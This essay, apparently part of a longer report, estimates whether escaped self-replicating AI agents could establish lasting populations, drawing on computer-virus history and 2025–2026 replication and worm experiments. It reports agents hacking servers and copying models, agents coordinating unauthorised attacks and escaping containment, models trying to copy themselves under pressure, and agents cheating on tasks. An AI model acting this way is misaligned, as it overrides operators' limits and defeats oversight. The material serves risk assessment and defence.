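Raising R0 from 0.5 to 0.9 makes establishment almost nine times as likely, even though the original strain still can't cause an epidemic. The chance that a chain produces a variant also rises with its length, from one in 1,000 for a chain of two cases to almost one in 20 for a chain of 50. A long failing chain may therefore be good evidence that the present R is below one and still carry a higher risk than a short one of producing a strain with an R above one.

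If the replicator needs several changes, the chance of establishment is roughly proportional to µ raised to the number of changes, so it can be very small. Establishment is more likely if partial changes improve transmission and less likely if they impair it.

Antia and colleagues were particularly concerned about monkeypox. Smallpox vaccination gave about 85 per cent protection against it, but this protection was waning because vaccination had stopped. They expected longer chains of human infection as a result, giving the virus more chances to adapt. An upper bound calculated from failures in a vaccinated population would therefore have been too low for a later, less protected one. Designers of live vaccines have to consider the same mechanism. *Evolutionary reversion of live viral vaccines* explains that a weakened strain with an R0 below one must die out before it evolves an R0 above one.

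A virus can establish without long chains of transmission appearing first. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a virus that needed three changes to reach an R0 of 2. When the first two changes barely helped it to spread, one simulated series had 6,173 introductions before the virus established, and only 0.16 per cent of the outbreaks in that series exceeded two cases. When the second change raised R0 to 0.9, much larger clusters appeared before the virus established. The clusters of H5N1 bird flu recorded in Indonesia were compatible with both patterns.

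Where change is gradual, health authorities can look for outbreaks that are unusual compared with earlier ones. In the simulations, an alarm based on total outbreak size went off an average of 5.8 cases into a true emergence. Tracking daily cases as well reduced that to 4.2, but raised the number of false alarms before each emergence from 0.7 to about one.

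## What the record of computer viruses shows about failed introductions

Records of introductions usually leave out most of the failures. The computer viruses of the 1990s are a partial exception, because researchers collected them whether or not they spread. These viruses were pieces of code, typically a few thousand bytes long, that attached copies of themselves to programs or disks. By 1998 programmers had written about 20,000 of them, and only a few hundred had turned up in real incidents. The other 98 per cent or so count as failed introductions only if they had a chance to spread.

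### Wild viruses and zoo viruses

A virus is "in the wild" if it is spreading among ordinary users' computers, while a "zoo" virus is known only from collections. Gordon's *What is Wild?* (1997) traces the phrase "in the wild" to Dave Chess of IBM, who used it around 1990 for viruses that had caused real incidents.

In July 1993, the antivirus researcher Joe Wells began a register of viruses found in the wild, based on reports from colleagues in several countries. The register never measured how common a virus was. The July issue of *The WildList* (1993) named 104 viruses. For 67 of them, at least two contributors had reported the virus or one had noted it at more than one site. The other 37 had only a single report each. Later issues put a virus on the main list only if two contributors had reported it, and Wells (1995) wrote in *The WildList* that he removed any virus that nobody had reported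 for about a year and a half. By December 1997 the list had 46 contributors, who had to identify each virus from a sample.

Researchers at IBM published counts of both kinds. The table's figures for 1991 come from *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (Kephart and White, 1992), those for 1995 from *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995), those for 1997 from *Fighting Computer Viruses* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues), and those for 1998 from *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research* (White, 1998).

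| Date | Viruses known | Ever seen in real incidents | Seen in the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1991 | More than 700 | 15 to 20% | 83 |
| Mid-1995 | Thousands | Less than 10% | About 110 |
| 1997 | More than 10,000 | About 5% | Not given |
| 1998 | About 20,000 | A few hundred viruses | Not given |

The share of collected viruses seen in incidents fell steeply, even though the number seen in a year rose, because collections were growing faster than the wild population. Part of that growth came from how viruses were counted, since Kephart and White generally treated two viruses as different if at least several bytes of code didn't match.

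### A model of spread between computers

In 1991, Kephart and White modelled computers as points in a directed graph, where an arrow from one computer to another means that disks or programs pass in that direction. The exchange can be one-way, as when an office installs a supplier's programs and sends none back. An infected computer passes the virus on at a birth rate, totalled over all its outgoing arrows, and its owner finds and removes the virus at a death rate. R0 is the birth rate divided by the death rate, provided that most of the computers the infected one can reach are still clean.

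A virus can spread widely only if its R0 is above one. If any computer is equally likely to infect any other, White gives the chance that such a virus spreads widely from one infected computer as 1 − (death rate)/(birth rate), which is Kendall's result for epidemics. As in the AgentWorm projection, the same expression gives the share of computers infected once the virus levels off. One of White and colleagues' simulations had 100 computers and a birth rate five times the death rate. For these values, the formula gives a 20 per cent chance that the virus dies out early and a plateau of about 80 infected computers if it doesn't.

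### Hundreds of introductions that went nowhere

From 1990, IBM collected reports from a fixed group of several hundred thousand PCs in large organisations. Users there had antivirus software and knew whom to tell when it found a virus. IBM counted each arrival of a virus from outside as one incident, however many PCs it went on to infect. For each incident, IBM recorded the virus, the date, the place and the number of PCs infected.

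While the organisations were still adopting these measures, the average incident infected 3.4 PCs. In 1991 the average was 1.6, and 80 per cent of incidents involved one PC or none. If each incident began with one infected PC, the method for estimating R from the sizes of failed outbreaks gives about 0.7 for the earlier period and 0.4 for 1991. Both estimates are somewhat low, because an incident counts as zero PCs if users found the virus on a disk before it infected any PC.

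Kephart and White concluded that the monitored group was below the threshold and couldn't sustain a virus by itself. Incidents with uncommon viruses were rarely close together in time or place, which supports their view that nearly all of them came from outside the group.

By 1995, well-prepared organisations had about one incident per quarter for every 1,000 PCs, or hundreds of introductions per quarter across the whole group. Yet several of the same viruses were holding steady or becoming more common in the outside world. In 1991, Stoned was one of the two most common viruses and was still on the rise. Its code was the same everywhere, but its R0 was above one in the world at large and below one in these offices. Anyone who watched only the monitored PCs would have seen a long run of failures and concluded that Stoned couldn't spread.

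### Why exchange among a few people made fade-out likely

Most people in the early 1990s swapped disks and programs with only a few others, so an infected PC kept exposing the same machines. Suppose an infected PC makes two infectious contacts on average before its owner cleans it, and cleaned PCs stay clean. If every contact reaches a different PC, R0 is 2 and a virus that starts on one PC dies out half the time. If all the contacts go to the same three partners, some reach PCs that already have the virus. Each infected PC then causes an average of only 1.2 new infections, and the chance of dying out rises to 69 per cent.

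The waste is greater if the partners also swap with one another, as coworkers do. Kephart and colleagues describe software sharing as extraordinarily cliquish, meaning that if Alice shares with Bob and Bob with Carol, Alice and Carol probably share too. In a closed circle of five people, a virus can infect all five PCs within weeks and still die out when they are cleaned. To persist, it has to spread from each infected circle to more than one new circle on average.

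Local exchange is also consistent with how fast and where the real viruses spread. A successful virus grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially and took about a year to level off. In 1991, the monitored group encountered 35 different viruses in North America and 69 elsewhere, and the most common viruses differed between the two.

But local exchange doesn't explain how rare the successful viruses remained. In simulations, sparse sharing lowered the plateau, but not enough to match the data. White called this a mystery. If a virus levels off at one computer in 1,000, the simple formula implies an R0 of about 1.001, and it seems hard to believe that nearly every successful virus would have a birth rate only that slightly above its death rate. He suggested that viruses might never reach their plateau because the computing environment changes first, or that a few heavily infected communities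 might keep reinfecting the rest.

Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) proposed another mechanism for well-protected businesses, a "kill signal". When someone finds a virus, the people they exchange software with check their own machines. This works like contact tracing and raises the virus's death rate where it is spreading.

### Five explanations for the missing viruses

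White was also puzzled that so few viruses had "gotten lucky", which he thought made sense only if birth rates were close to death rates. His inference holds if every virus was released and had an R0 above one. If each was released as a single copy, they would all need an R0 of about 1.05 for chance alone to stop 95 per cent of them. With ten independent founders each, the R0 would have to be 1.005. A mix of viruses that could spread and viruses that could not is far more plausible. If nine in ten had no chance of spreading and the rest had an R0 of 2, 95 per cent of single-copy releases would also fail.

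Many viruses probably had no chance of spreading because nobody released them or because they barely worked. Gordon examined viruses that enthusiasts exchanged on electronic bulletin boards in 1992–93 and found that most weren't spreading anywhere. Some zoo viruses are hard to copy even in a laboratory. Others worked but had an R0 below one, and *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* gives this as part of the reason so few known viruses appeared in incidents.

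If nobody ever found a virus outside a collection, the incident records can't distinguish these causes from bad luck. Of the 73 viruses outside the ten most common in 1991, half caused only one incident in the monitored group. Those viruses had certainly been released, but a single incident is compatible with an R0 above or below one.

Later releases could in principle help distinguish a weak virus from an unlucky one. A virus with an R0 of 1.5 has only a 4 per cent chance of failing in all of eight single-copy releases, so if people kept releasing zoo viruses, the unlucky ones should eventually have spread. *The WildList*, Bontchev's critique from about 1999, reports that viruses known for a long time almost never joined the list. This suggests that bad luck was a minor cause of failure, but the evidence is weak because nobody counted the releases, and by then antivirus programs recognised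 the old viruses and removed them without prompting anyone to file a report.

Such silent removals can make a virus look extinct while it is still spreading. When reports of a virus called Cascade had almost stopped, the antivirus developer Alan Solomon deliberately released a version of his program that couldn't remove it. Many reports followed, because users now needed help. Bontchev also describes a later virus, Groov, that sent a file to his company's server from many of the machines it infected. The files indicated tens of thousands of infected machines, but the company had received only two reports with the sample that the WildList required. At a rate of one usable report per 10,000 infections, a virus that had infected 1,000 machines would have a 90 per cent chance of producing no usable report.

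Antivirus software is the fourth explanation. It clearly made incidents smaller inside the monitored organisations, but White and colleagues doubted that it caused the large changes worldwide. Even older programs detected all the common viruses, yet some of those viruses were declining while others spread. The researchers' conclusion is more credible because they produced antivirus software and admitted that they would have liked a different answer. But it applies to viruses that had already become common. Updates may still have stopped many new viruses while they were rare, since developers have plenty of time to respond to a virus that needs a year to spread.

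A public scare in 1992 prompted a brief clean-up that had little lasting effect. News reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of hard disks on 6 March, so people bought antivirus software and checked their PCs. They found other viruses far more often than Michelangelo. Incident reports fell for a few months and then rose again, as one would expect if the surviving viruses still had an R0 above one.

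The fifth explanation, changes in the machines, has the best evidence. Viruses that infected program files caused about half of all incidents in the early 1990s but little more than a tenth by mid-1995. Boot viruses, which infect the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, caused the rest. The researchers traced the shift to Windows 3.0 and 3.1. In their laboratory, Windows often couldn't start when a typical file virus was in memory, so users had to get rid of the virus even if they didn't know they had one. Many boot viruses didn't stop Windows from starting, and they spread while it was running. In 1994, the team predicted that boot viruses would keep rising and file viruses would keep falling, and both did.

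Jerusalem, a file virus that had been among the most common in 1990, caused five incidents in the monitored group in 1994. Brain, a boot virus, couldn't infect hard disks and almost vanished once most PCs had one. Stoned, another boot virus, copied itself only to disks in a PC's first drive, and declined as 3.5-inch drives replaced the 5.25-inch drives on which it had spread. Windows 95 then caused a steep fall in boot viruses generally.

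These declines are common-cause failures of established populations. They explain why particular families disappeared from the wild, but not why thousands of other viruses never reached it.

### When the first contacts no longer need people

The proportion of zoo viruses depended on the technology of the time. From 1995, macro viruses spread in word-processing documents, which people exchange more often than programs. Gordon reports that researchers found most new macro virus variants already spreading. Macro viruses contained readable source code, so others could easily alter and release them. Many also still worked after accidental damage that would have disabled an ordinary virus.

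Automatic scanning of networks changed the odds much more. A scanning worm picks network addresses, tries to break into any machines it finds there, and copies itself without waiting for anyone to share a disk. Suppose that it tries ten addresses a second, that one in 100,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine, and that each copy runs for a day on average before someone stops it. Each copy then infects about 8.6 machines while vulnerable ones are plentiful, and a single founder's line dies out only about 12 per cent of the time. The worm can reach any address, so it isn't confined to circles of colleagues as earlier viruses were.

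Worm outbreaks also ended differently. White described worms as episodic, spreading within hours before people remove them and close the opening they used. This resembles burnout after a first wave more than the steady low level of the disk viruses.

Unequal connections also weaken the original model, which assumes that every computer has a similar number of contacts. Physics World's *Internet aids the spread of computer viruses* reports a 2001 calculation by the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani that the Internet has no epidemic threshold. The result depends on cleaned machines becoming infected again, as a researcher named Lloyd objects in eWeek's *Under the Microscope*. Even without a threshold, a virus can die out by chance, and it probably will if it starts on a machine with few connections.

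### What carries over to copies of AI agents

The 98 per cent figure doesn't apply to AI copies, because it includes viruses that nobody released. The contrast between the monitored offices and the rest of the world is still relevant, because it suggests that an assessor should estimate R0 separately for each kind of place an AI copy might reach, and count arrivals separately from the machines infected after each arrival.

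A virus's code was fixed, so when Stoned's disks went out of use, it couldn't switch to another drive, and a human programmer had to write a successor. An essay in Communications of the ACM (2020) suggests that a microbe may be better compared to the "programmer-code pair" than to the code alone. An AI agent that can rewrite its own methods would be both programmer and code, so a new operating system might only slow it down, and an error that would have disabled a virus might only make one attempt fail. Its failures would also be less informative, because a virus that fails to copy itself on a certain system will fail there every time, whereas an agent may try something else.

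Their size makes it harder for AI copies to establish than for computer viruses. A virus of a few thousand bytes fitted unnoticed on any floppy disk and ran on almost any PC. A model with 500 gigabytes of weights is about 100 million times as large. Copying it takes more than an hour over a connection of one gigabit per second, and running it requires hardware that few machines have. The transfer time and hardware requirements reduce the number of possible hosts and make a new copy easier to notice. An AI-driven worm that uses a model running elsewhere avoids the large transfer, but all its copies may depend on the same access to that model.

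Most owners of infected PCs in the 1990s weren't looking for viruses, so a virus had weeks or months to spread. Defenders who know that AI copies have escaped can search for them, warn one another and close accounts, so the monitored organisations are a closer comparison than the world's PCs as a whole. But the R of about 0.4 there in 1991 is for viruses that couldn't react when someone cleaned the first machine, whereas AI copies might.

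## How to estimate the chance that escaped AI copies establish

An estimate for escaped AI copies uses the same extinction equation as one for a virus or a beetle, but the inputs are much less certain. The mean number of new copies that each copy makes is roughly

R0 = T × s,

where T is the number of suitable machines that a copy finds and tries to take over in its lifetime, and s is the chance that an attempt produces another working copy. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 measured s under favourable conditions. They didn't measure T, because the researchers supplied the machines.

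### What counts as a copy, and what removes it

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, and install the model and its supporting software on new systems. The definition doesn't require an agent to steal its own weights, since they may already have leaked, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

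In this calculation, a founder is a running AI system that can set up another system with the same ability. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its subagents as one unit if they act as one system, so an agent that starts 50 helpers on one server counts as one founder.

One copy can also run across several machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of the AI company Anthropic describe experiments with small models on cheap devices. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, because no single box had enough memory. If the model stops when any box drops out, and each box has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out each day, the copy has a 54 per cent chance of stopping on the first day.

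The agents that Crawley and Tanaka consider could run more agents with stolen access keys, install an open-weight model on hijacked computers, or move their own weights to outside servers. The route they use affects the risk of a common-cause failure as well as R0, because a provider can cancel a stolen key but can't switch off an open-weight model on somebody else's hardware.

A copy counts as removed once it can no longer make more copies, for example because it has been shut down, lost access or used up its computing budget. A copy that keeps running but refuses to replicate leaves no offspring, though it doesn't count as removed.

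### From separate skills to working copies

RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests the skills that replication requires: obtaining resources, extracting model weights, installing copies on new computers and keeping them running. Five leading models succeeded at many of the component tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If tries are independent, a 7 per cent chance of success per try is enough to reach those odds. An escaped copy would also have to complete the steps in sequence, which RepliBench didn't test.

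In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested the steps together. Their agents had to break into a server with a planted weakness, transfer a model and its software, and get the new copy running. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model that carried out the task | Runs | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
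|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 also scored 33 per cent. Progress was fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had scored 6 per cent, and GPT-5, released that August, had scored 0 per cent. Companies have since released stronger models, so the best current models would probably score higher on the same test.

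The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 is the rate at which it installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Outside users can't access the weights of Claude or GPT models, so those models installed Qwen instead of copying themselves. An Opus founder would therefore leave Qwen offspring, which would reproduce at Qwen's lower rate. If Qwen's R0 is below one, even a very capable founder only delays extinction.

A copy also counted as working if it answered requests, even if it could not make another. Air and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which the agents had to start the next attacker on the new machine without help from the researchers' software. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. That 6 per cent is closer to the quantity used in the extinction equation, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 20 per cent.

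The success rate also fell at each step in a chain of copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 19 per cent of runs at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The servers at each step had different weaknesses, so the fall doesn't show that copies lose ability. The refusal rate varied more, from zero at the second step to 78 per cent at the third. If refusals count as failures, the third-step success rate drops from 6 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

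In a separate demonstration, after a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through three further machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes. The team then stopped it. If each step succeeded as often as in the main test, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 tries. The demonstration shows that such chains are possible but is weak evidence of how often they would happen.

### A worm that keeps trying

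Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an isolated network of 33 machines resembling a company's. They started one AI agent worm outside the network and let it and its copies run for seven days without human help. Across 15 runs, the worm installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

Only 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but different copies kept trying the same machines. When copies did take over a machine, they got a new copy running on it 88 per cent of the time, using installation tools the researchers had written. Repeated attempts are one reason a success rate per attempt can understate the number of offspring.

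The worm could also use weaknesses published after its language model's training ended. Given public information about them, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to take control of the three machines that had such weaknesses. Copies that can switch to another weakness when defenders fix one are less likely to fail together than copies of a conventional worm.

The copies still depended on shared computing power, because most machines in the network couldn't run the language model and copies there sent queries to a model running elsewhere. In the main experiment, Guan and colleagues supplied the models from a common pool. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

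### Copies on household devices

Zhou and Freeman tested whether replication needs powerful servers. A model with nine billion parameters got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them.

In a further test, the researchers placed a worm on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and told the worm to spread. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the only open-weight model to complete the process was GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With only five trials, the 95 per cent interval for that success rate runs from 28 to 99 per cent.

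Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think a population on household devices might then double every few days, but the copies would probably work slowly. The television boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text), so a plan that needed 100,000 tokens would take about three days.

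Smaller models run faster and fit on more devices, but they make more mistakes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap single-board computer. It produced 13 tokens a second and passed six of eight simple checks, but it also issued a command for a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices. The test used only six prompts on one evening, but it illustrates a likely trade-off. A smaller model can find more machines able to run it and still have a lower R0 because more of its attempts fail.

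The Anthropic study also found that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

Suppose each copy finds two suitable devices in its lifetime and setup is the only obstacle. If setup succeeds 45 per cent of the time, each copy produces 0.9 new copies on average and every line eventually dies out. At 84 per cent, the average is 1.68. If the success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent immediately after the founder's own attempts, the founder's line would have a 68 per cent chance of surviving. Applying the founder's rate to all its descendants would give a chance of zero. The real improvement was presumably more gradual, which would leave the early generations at greater risk.

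### Why these results don't give an R0

The small networks prevent a direct estimate of R0. Every copy except the founder has exactly one parent, so a run that starts with one copy and ends with N has produced N − 1 offspring. The average over all N copies is (N − 1)/N, which is always below one. In Guan and colleagues' experiment it is about 0.95, and it would be below one even if the worm could have infected thousands of machines. R0 has to be estimated from the early copies, but that is hard here because the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially.

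Nobody tried to remove the copies in either experiment. Palisade's servers had none of the usual layers of defence, and Guan and colleagues' network had no antivirus or intrusion-detection software. Without removal, a copy has no natural lifetime over which to count its offspring. A population that never loses members can't die out, so its survival in such a network is no evidence that R0 exceeds one.

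The researchers also prepared the targets. All 33 machines in the worm experiment had at least one weakness that the worm could in principle exploit. Palisade told its agents which server to attack, and each server stored a password where a successful intruder could find it. Air and colleagues think that outside the laboratory, the main bottleneck would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors. Their larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end processors, while the smaller models need only one.

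The table converts the Palisade success rates into the number of suitable servers a copy would have to find and attack in its lifetime.

| Success rate per server | Servers needed for R0 = 1 | For R0 = 1.5 | For R0 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 | 25 | 50 |
| 19% | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 33% | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 81% | 1 or 2 | 2 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the copies are as capable as Opus 4.6, which they weren't in the test. Real servers are harder to break into than the prepared ones, so each copy would need to find more of them. But a population could grow even at a 6 per cent success rate if each copy found 20 suitable servers. The AgentWorm projection has a similar gap, because Zhang and colleagues assumed the number of contacts rather than measuring it.

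Finally, the researchers told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate from the tendency to try. They cite one set of tests in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when their operation was under pressure, but also the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts even as measured replication ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. If only half of the copies in each introduction tried to replicate, R0 would halve. But identical copies may all make the same choice, in which case half of introductions would fail completely and the rest would keep their full R0.

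This question mostly disappears when a person releases the copies deliberately, because that person can instruct them to spread and, with an open-weight model, train away refusals.

### What the critics dispute

Anthropic's study drew the sharpest criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" because Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, their instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

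Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on success in the real world because of the open access. They also report that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, so the devices didn't carry everything they would need to reproduce by themselves. Under the strict definition of a founder, the eight machines and the server were closer to one system.

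Kurtzer is right that the experiment doesn't demonstrate an independent population. His objections apply less to the other two studies, because their agents had to break into the machines, and the new copies in Palisade's chain ran their own models. Even if all his objections hold, an assessor can still use the results as upper estimates for particular steps. Together, the studies show that copying is less of a barrier than it was in 2025. They don't show how often copies would find machines or how soon someone would remove the copies.

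### Threat models and forecasts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Air and colleagues credit it with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Much of the later discussion has been about how capable such agents need to be.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares GPT-5 with an estimated threshold for autonomous replication, using the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5 managed tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes, while the threshold was tasks that take weeks. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that this length doubles roughly every four months. If that rate held from GPT-5's release in August 2025, leading models would reach 40 hours around the end of 2026 and 160 hours about eight months later. Task length is only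 a rough guide to the chance of success per attempt, and it does not measure the supply of vulnerable machines.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 investigation of whether AI agents could start unauthorised deployments inside the companies that develop them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and cheating is one reason an agent might take computing power without permission. Copies inside a company would have suitable hardware nearby, so the first few could be easy to make. But the company would control all the machines, so a shutdown that removes every copy is more likely than on the open internet.

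AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had dropped it from its list of such thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

Forecasts also differ on whether replicators would be large or small. The post *algorithmic perfection* describes a hopeful case in which models of up to 70 billion parameters stay far below the 40-hour level that it attributes to METR. Models capable of replication would then be large, like Agent-1 or Agent-2 in the fictional 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, and would need much more computing power. Few machines could run them, and they would be easier to find.

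The 2026 experiments count against this, but not decisively. Qwen3.6-27B, with only 27 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test, and Guan and colleagues' worm used a model that fits on a single graphics processor. But in Anthropic's test, the smaller models couldn't complete the whole process. All three experiments also removed obstacles that a larger model might handle better.

### Breaking out is only the first step

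The best-known real incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. Crawley and Tanaka describe how OpenAI's agents created a message board inside the company's systems, shared discoveries about security weaknesses there and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts this with incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. OpenAI's models had gained internet access through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models already had it because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, so Anthropic's models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

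In both cases models crossed a boundary that was supposed to contain them. To establish, a copy also has to keep running on resources that the original operator can't simply switch off, and it and its successors have to add copies faster than they lose them.

Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting agents that are already running as a form of population growth, and they cite the OpenAI incident as an example. By that definition, the agents did gain new members. But if OpenAI launches the recruits and pays for their computers, their number depends on how many tasks the company starts. The 1,200 or so agents that reportedly used the board would be a very large founding group compared with any beetle release, but the company could still remove them all with a single decision. Stopping OpenAI's agents would not have stopped any copies already running on computers elsewhere.

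In October 2026, after these incidents, Zhou and Freeman wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted by Saxton). The incidents are therefore better evidence about how often founders may arrive than about their R0. An assessor would greatly overestimate the chance of establishment by counting each breakout as an establishment, but would underestimate it by counting each as a failed one. Agents that never tried to make independent copies provide no evidence about whether such copies would survive.

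### Chances for five founders

Suppose five copies escape, each able to make more. No experiment supports a single value of R0 or k, so the table covers a range of assumptions. The last column also assumes a 50 per cent chance that a shared event, such as a cancelled key or an effective search for a common signature, removes every copy before the population establishes.

| Assumed R0 | k | Chance of establishment | With a 50% chance of a shared failure |
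|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Any | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 87% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 1 | Over 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 59% | 29% |
| 3 from ten copies up, 0.8 below ten | 1 | 22% | 11% |

In the first row, extinction is certain but not immediate. Five founders with an R0 of 0.8 make 20 further copies on average before the last one disappears, and someone who saw those new copies could mistake them for proof of establishment. The zero chance of establishment holds only if notes or new methods don't raise R0 above one before the copies die out.

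For AI copies, a low k seems more plausible than a k of one, though no experiment has tested this. Suitable machines are probably clustered, so a copy that reaches a company with many powerful servers may make dozens of others, while most copies find no suitable machine. If k is 0.1 and R0 is 1.5, about three-quarters of copies leave no offspring, and even a group of five founders will usually die out.

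The last row describes copies that need to cooperate in groups of at least ten. If the minimum group size were in the hundreds, as in Crawley and Tanaka's main example, five founders would have almost no chance of establishing.

With an R0 of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, raising the number of founders from five to 50 increases the chance of establishment from 30 to 97 per cent. With the shared 50 per cent risk, the chance rises only from 15 to 48 per cent. If five copies escape on each of ten independent occasions, and each escape has a 15 per cent chance of establishing, the chance that at least one establishes is 80 per cent.

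### Which measurement would help most

Learning whether R0 is above or below one would narrow the range of estimates most. If R0 is 0.8, the estimate for five founders is close to zero, whatever k is and whatever risks the copies share. Knowing only that k is 0.1 would still leave a range from zero to 59 per cent, and knowing only the risk of a shared failure would leave a range almost as wide.

The most useful experiment would therefore count how many working copies each copy makes before it is removed, including the many copies that make none. These counts would also give an estimate of k. Researchers would need an isolated network with a realistic mix of machines, most of them secure, and defenders who respond as they would at work. The agents would have to find the vulnerable machines themselves.

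Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Researchers would need to follow about 30 copies to distinguish an R0 of 1.5 from 0.8 with reasonable confidence if k is 1, and about 200 if k is 0.1. They should follow early copies through their whole lifetimes and stop adding new ones to the sample before weak machines run low. Starting separate runs with two, four and eight copies would also help show whether there is a minimum group size.

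Measuring the parts separately would cost less. Surveys of internet-facing servers could estimate how many have both suitable hardware and a weakness that current models can exploit. Security teams could place decoy copies, which would not need to replicate, on real networks with the owners' permission and record how long they last. Neither figure would measure how well an agent searches, but a very low density of suitable servers would limit R0 even for a capable agent.

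### Tracing and isolation for software

Shutting down a copy, disconnecting its machine or cancelling its access is like isolating a patient in an epidemic, but may often come too late. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. By then a copy would probably have tried every suitable machine it could find.

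If R0 is 3 and defenders eventually find 90 per cent of copies, the effect depends on how many offspring those copies have made before they are found. If they have made three-quarters of their offspring, the mean number of offspring per copy falls only to 2.3. If they have made a quarter, it falls to 0.98, which is just below 1 and so makes extinction certain.

A slower replicator gives defenders more time. If a population on household devices doubled every three days with no removals, each copy would make a new one every 4.3 days on average. R0 would then be about 0.7 if defenders removed copies after an average of three days, and 2.3 if removal took ten days. But few people monitor a television box, so copies on such devices could last much longer than copies on a company's servers.

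Transferring a large model is something like an early symptom, because sending 119 gigabytes to another machine is visible before the new copy starts running. An automatic check could in principle block the transfer. Network scanning and unusual processor use are other signs. Air and colleagues warn that large transfers are routine in AI work and that their agents used several transfer methods. Small models are even harder to detect this way, and Saxton's was only 768 megabytes.

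Tracing would start from the records on a captured machine. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the weights moved directly from one machine to the next, so investigators could use network logs to identify both the parent and the offspring. In some runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, which removes that link, although the connection used to control the new machine might still appear in the logs. With an R0 of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, the parent found by tracing back from a randomly chosen copy would have made between 16 and 17 others on average.

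Public health authorities can often order isolation throughout a country, but escaped copies may run on machines with many owners in many countries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that there may be no single party able to shut down such a population. It also describes agents that keep running after an organisation believes it has retired them. The organisation that launched the agents can reduce that risk by checking which ones are still running and cancelling all their access when a task ends, before any of them starts a population elsewhere.
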